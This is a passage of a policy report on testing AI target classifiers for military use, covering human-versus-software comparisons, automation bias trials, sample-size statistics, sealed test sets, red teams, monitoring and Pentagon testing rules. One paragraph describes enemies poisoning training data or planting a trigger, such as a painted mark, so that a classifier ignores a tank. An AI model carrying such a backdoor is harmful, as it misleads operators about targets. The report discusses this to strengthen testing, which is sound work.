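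When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. In the Patriot losses of 2003, operators trusted a wrong classification. A general instruction to trust the software more, or less, would have helped in one case and made the other worse.

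The public numbers don't support the claim that a machine "can't be worse than a human". In the comparison Bloomberg published, soldiers identified 84% of tanks and Maven about 60%, though possibly on different images.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, people and software examine the same images, including plenty with no target. Whoever selects the images must not know how either performed on them. An analyst in a command post may also have radio intercepts and a map, so a test without these will underestimate what people can do.

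Test conditions should also match those in operational use. A rested analyst with one clear picture is a poor stand-in for someone in the tenth hour of a shift, and testing a classifier in summer is a poor guide to how it will perform in snow. The comparison should also include analysts using the software, since that is how Maven works. If they do worse than analysts working alone, the software's better score by itself hardly matters.

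Testers then have to decide how much each kind of error costs. In an invented trial, two groups examine 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers:

| | Launchers missed | Other vehicles wrongly flagged | Total errors | Cost if a wrong flag counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 20 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Analysts with software | 5 | 20 | 25 | 105 |

The analysts with the software make fewer errors, but they do more harm if wrongly flagging a vehicle is five times as bad as missing a launcher. If missing a launcher is five times as bad as wrongly flagging a vehicle, the weighted error totals are 110 for the analysts alone and 45 for those with the software. Either weighting could be reasonable, depending on whether the launchers are in a city or about to fire on one. The testers should set the weights before they see the results, or they may pick weights that favour the group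 they prefer.

The comparison should also count total errors, since faster targeting means more decisions. If people working alone assessed 100 targets a day and got 10% wrong, they would make 10 errors a day. At 5,000 targets a day, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2% to keep the total at 10. A commander might argue that hitting more targets ends the war sooner, or that precise strikes replace shelling that would have killed more people. Either could be true, but a lower error rate per target isn't enough to prove it, so the comparison would have to cover the whole campaign.

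### Experiments that would decide the two claims

A military could test whether reviewers catch a classifier's errors by collecting several hundred alarms from operational use, each independently confirmed as true or false. It would mix true and false alarms in the proportion expected on a mission and give them to serving analysts at the pace of a real command post. Each analyst would see the classifier's label on a random half of the images and no label on the rest. If analysts reject 90% of the false alarms without a label but only 60% with one, the difference is automation bias. If they reject only 60% with or without a label, but reject 90% of harmless vehicles chosen at random, the analysts and the classifier are making the same errors, and a different sensor would help more than better training.

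The experiment should repeat this with 20 seconds, two minutes and ten minutes per image. Telling a 60% rejection rate from a 90% one takes only a few dozen false alarms in each group. To reach 90% precision on the launcher alarms, reviewers would have to reject at least 99% of false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that they do takes about 300 independent judgements without a mistake. These should come from many analysts and scenes, since one careful officer's results don't show what the others would do.

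To test whether the software reduces errors compared with unaided people, the military would randomly assign recorded missions to teams with and without it. Both teams would get the same intelligence, hours and rules of engagement, and neither would know the correct identifications. If the true error rates were 10% without the software and 6% with it, about 720 independent objects per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Missions from a place or season absent from the training data would need their own comparison, because an overall average could hide that the classifier reduces errors in the desert but increases them in snow.

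The teams should also be free to decide how many targets to nominate, because teams with software could have a lower error rate per decision but nominate so many more targets that they make more errors in total and put more civilians at risk.

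## Tests that resemble operational use

Both experiments on reviewers need images like those from a real mission, and correct identifications that the participants have not seen. A realistic test of the classifier needs much more of the same material, because it has to cover every kind of scene in which a unit might use the software. Armed forces can collect most of this material in peacetime, on test ranges and over their own territory.

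### Choosing the conditions

The testers start with a claim that a test could disprove, for example that the classifier flags at least 90% of missile launchers and fewer than 0.01% of other vehicles. They fix the software version and confidence threshold so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Then they list the operating conditions in which the claim has to hold, as radar researchers did with their extended operating conditions. For a drone, the list might contain fields, forest and town; clear weather, rain and snow; three viewing angles; day and night; and vehicles with and without camouflage nets.

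These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, and a second type of camera would double that to 216. Nine carefully chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as snow with nets or forest at night. But those nine would miss at least 81 of the 171 possible sets of three conditions, so a classifier that fails only on netted vehicles in snow at night might pass.

### How many non-targets a test needs

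If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of non-targets, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no false alarms can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. For small error rates, the highest p they can't rule out is about

p = 3 / n

because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. A run of 300 non-targets without a false alarm therefore shows only that the rate is below about 1%. The launcher search needed a rate of roughly 0.01% for 90% of its alarms to be right. Showing that takes about 30,000 non-targets without one false alarm.

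A good classifier can easily fail such a strict test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 30,000 non-targets without a false alarm. Testers can give it a better chance by using more non-targets and allowing some false alarms. Each row of the table gives the same 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

| False alarms allowed | Non-targets needed (about) | Chance that a classifier with a 0.005% rate passes |
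|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 12 | 195,000 | 81% |

The limit has to hold in each combination of conditions separately. Testing nine combinations with 30,000 non-targets each requires 270,000 non-targets, and testing all 108 requires more than 3 million. If the testers spread 30,000 non-targets evenly over the nine combinations, each would get about 3,300. A test with no errors would then show only that the error rate in each combination was below 0.09%, which is nine times the limit.

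Footage of ordinary vehicles is fairly easy to collect. A military can fly its drone over a motorway in its own country, where there are no enemy launchers, and count every alarm as false without labelling any images. If 1,500 vehicles an hour drive past, filming 30,000 takes 20 hours. But filming 30,000 heavy lorries that a classifier might mistake for a launcher would take 300 hours if only 100 of them pass each hour.

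### Why video frames don't count separately

Suppose a drone films 100 sheds for ten seconds each, at 30 frames a second, and the classifier never flags one. The frames of one shed are nearly identical, so a classifier that gets the first right will probably get the other 299 right too. With 100 sheds as the sample, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the false-positive rate. A developer who counted all 30,000 frames as separate trials could claim a rate below 0.01%.

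Statisticians use a standard formula for samples that fall between these extremes:

effective sample = frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per object, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the errors are on frames of the same object. With 300 frames per shed, even a ρ of 0.1 reduces 30,000 frames to the equivalent of about 970 independent objects, which gives an upper limit of 0.3%. Sheds in one village may also share a design, and everything filmed on one afternoon has the same light. Testers therefore learn more from short flights over many places than from long flights over a few.

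Measuring recall takes far fewer objects, but they are harder to get. A test with about 140 independent targets would measure a recall near 90% to within 5 percentage points. A military that has captured two launchers can film each of them 70 times, from new angles and in new places, but the test would still cover only two launchers. If the enemy's other launchers have different cabins or fuel tanks, the classifier's recall on them could differ from the test result by well over 5 points.

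### The sealed test set and the opposing team

An organisation independent of the developers should hold the test images and their labels, run the software the developers submit, and report the results. Even then, a supplier who can keep trying will eventually pass by chance. If a supplier submits 20 poor versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Limiting the number of attempts and replacing some of the images after each one both help.

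Next, an opposing team tries to beat the classifier. Its members should be able to watch the software's output and change their methods, as the US Marines did in DARPA's trial. They can hang nets, park launchers among civilian lorries, cover hot engines and build decoys, which the testers label as non-targets. The testers should report these results separately because they indicate what a determined enemy could do, not the average error rate.

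The opposing team would miss some sabotage. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes enemies feeding a system false sensor data, corrupting its training data, or tampering with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The team can fake sensor data on a test range. But if a painted mark makes the classifier ignore a tank, testing it on even a million images without that mark won't reveal the tampering.

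The testers then publish recall, the false-positive rate and calibration for each condition, at least to the units that will use the software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that the US Congress require something similar before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to fill in a standard "model card" listing the assessments performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. A unit with such a card could see, for example, that nobody had tested its classifier in forests.

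### Monitoring after fielding

Test results go out of date when the enemy, the season or the software changes. The Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, described in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells teams to keep testing after fielding and to watch for drift in the data, changes in how units use the system, and loss of skill among its operators.

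For example, suppose a classifier had 50% precision in testing, meaning half its alarms were right. Each week, analysts determine whether 100 randomly chosen alarms were right, and warn the commander if fewer than 40 were. If precision is still 50%, they will give a false warning about once a year on average. If it has fallen to 30%, there is a 98% chance that they will give a warning that week.

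This check can't detect a fall in recall. To measure recall, a unit could drive captured vehicles through the drone's field of view at recorded times, as the British police laboratory did with its volunteers. This is practical behind the unit's own lines, but over enemy territory it would have to rely on the wartime audits already described.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result, such as by raising the threshold, returning to the previous version, or no longer using the software in that condition. Eisner reports that when GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of the answers may change.

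### What the rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version calls for realistic developmental and operational testing against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and for retesting when the software changes. These requirements cover much of the test described above, but the directive sets no sample size or maximum error rate. It applies to weapon systems, so a program that only marks objects for analysts may fall outside it.

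In Britain, JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on AI in general, calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. The National Academies' 2023 study advised the US Air Force to put one senior leader in charge of testing AI. The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI include verification and real-time monitoring, but they come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told Eisner that the memo is "not a department instruction".

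The law of war sets no maximum error rate, even in the duty to take feasible precautions in an attack, which Human Rights Watch relies on. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps leading to a strike.

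The lack of a numerical threshold is reasonable, because a 5% false-positive rate could be acceptable in an empty desert and disastrous in a city, and the lawfulness of an attack also depends on what else the commander knows. But a legal reviewer who must consider "some or all circumstances" needs to know how the classifier performs in each of them, which requires results reported by condition rather than a single score on clean test data.

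### Fewer testers and more waivers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen realistic weapons testing for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the forces more lethal and efficient, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered.

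GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. The full cut would leave almost six programs for each civilian position, up from 1.4. Staff told GAO that they had received more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. They feared that more weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. This prediction comes from people whose own office had shrunk, but it is plausible for target classifiers, because someone who doesn't know the field could easily accept 30,000 video frames as 30,000 trials.

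The Department of War's January 2026 strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive the law requiring operational testing before a major weapon enters full production. But a classifier, or an update to one, may be too small to count as a major weapon, in which case the board can waive most of the testing rules that apply to it. Staff at the test office also told GAO that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route, called the middle tier, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

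The strategy does require measurements, but of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission. It says that usage and mission effect will be the main basis for deciding which AI systems get more money. A classifier that analysts open every day will score well on usage regardless of its precision. The measure of mission effect could include mistaken strikes if someone records them.

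The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for faster adoption and "rigorous" testing. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. By that definition, testing a classifier only in the conditions its developers planned for can't show that it is robust.

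The memorandum also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. Standard methods for testing AI were due for internal review by 3 October. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

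Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable and directs no funding to that work. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods, including the director of the National Security Agency. But it doesn't specify who will run the tests or collect the images, which is the expensive part.

The Pentagon's AI office would be an obvious candidate to run such tests. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the job of the office's Responsible AI Division is to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. But the division had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by that month, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times'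 *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the armed services were meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The division's three employees mostly provide guidance, while the armed services and agencies do the testing. GAO's findings suggest that few people at the centre could notice if one service's tests were much weaker than another's, but they don't show that any particular classifier is inaccurate. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but it had not carried them out by 22 October.

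### The cost of slow tests

Hegseth's main argument for these changes is that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (speech reported in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Shanahan makes the same point when he warns about outdated AI. While a test runs, troops either use untested versions of a classifier or keep an old one that may not recognise the enemy's new vehicles.

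In July 2026, GAO agreed in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Its remedy is to require mature technology first. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive programs largely lacked these practices.

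The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for it to formalise continuous user feedback in its test plans, because it considered its existing policy sufficient. GAO notes that, as of March 2026, officials planned to revise the department's testing policies by the end of the year.

Classifiers suit this kind of repeated testing because collecting the images is the slow part. Once testers have a sealed set of 270,000 images, software that processes ten a second can finish the set in seven and a half hours. Testers could check a weekly update overnight and compare it with the previous version in every condition. A Pentagon software instruction of September 2026 could make this routine. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction connects operational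 evaluation to the automated systems that deliver updates and requires teams to plan testing early.

An overnight test covers only conditions already in the set. If the enemy starts using a new kind of net, the testers need new images, because a high score on the old ones won't show how well the software handles the new net. The sealed set also becomes less useful as engineers keep adjusting software to its scores, as any test set does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour early fielding, recommend evaluation support teams at the military's regional commands. These teams could collect new images and label some of them where the software is in use.

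### Fielding in stages

A military can also avoid choosing between a full test and immediate use by increasing the classifier's role as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | Who uses the output | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Engineers only, who compare it with the analysts' work | False alarms and disagreements counted on local images |
| Searching | Analysts deciding where to look, or checking for civilians near a planned strike | Weekly checks of random alarms, and recall measured with known vehicles |
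| Nomination | Targeting staff, with confirmation from another source | A passed test in each condition where they will use it |

The hypothetical unit that made 84 errors in a year, whether it fielded its classifier early or waited three months for a test, might make slightly fewer by first running the software in the background. If it does this for two months while analysts make their usual 10 errors a month, and errors then fall to 6 a month, the total is 80 (2 × 10 + 10 × 6). This assumes that engineers learn as much from background running as from real use. They might learn less, because an enemy has no reason to adapt to software that isn't yet affecting strikes.

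Starting with narrow tasks also makes errors easier to notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes an experiment in which an algorithm took 10 seconds to suggest ways to attack a target, while a person took 16 minutes. Some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked, such as those that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Officers could spot this because they knew roughly what a good plan looked like. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programs, argued for limiting AI to such tasks at first. The experiment tested a planning tool, but a unit could introduce a target classifier the same way, starting with labels that analysts can check by eye, such as trucks.

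The Pentagon has adopted a form of staged approval for systems that detect and stop drones. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the system. That is reasonable for a base under drone attack, where no defence could be worse than a mediocre one. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

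Parts of the memo would be risky to copy for target classifiers. Officials must use test results from other services and commands to speed up approvals for the same threat. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", as worded in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Reusing results avoids needless repetition when the hardware and surroundings are the same. But Maven's software was reportedly right far less often in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, so a similar rule for classifiers would have to count new terrain as a material change.

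The memo also gives officials an incentive to approve requests, because an official who refuses one must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. A temporary approval is a useful safeguard only if it expires on a set date for any unit that has not produced the required error counts. Otherwise a busy commander has little reason to stop using a familiar tool, and the interim approval may become permanent without further evidence.

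The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons rely even more on evidence from use. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of robotic systems. Its leaders wrote in October that they will use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that their letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. Exercises with an opposing team could be excellent tests, but combat performance is weaker evidence because errors are hard to count during a war.

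It also matters who counts the errors. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational tests. Combining these roles can speed up repairs because testers and users work together. But it also lets the people who want to deploy a system judge whether it is ready, so an outside body would need to hold the sealed images and check at least a sample of the results.

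Staged fielding answers only part of Human Rights Watch's objection to experimenting on real people. The classifier's errors can't lead to a strike during the background stage, but they can during the searching stage, because analysts who look where the software points may find a target there and overlook civilians elsewhere. Software that selects people could reach the last stage only by passing a test with agreed correct answers.
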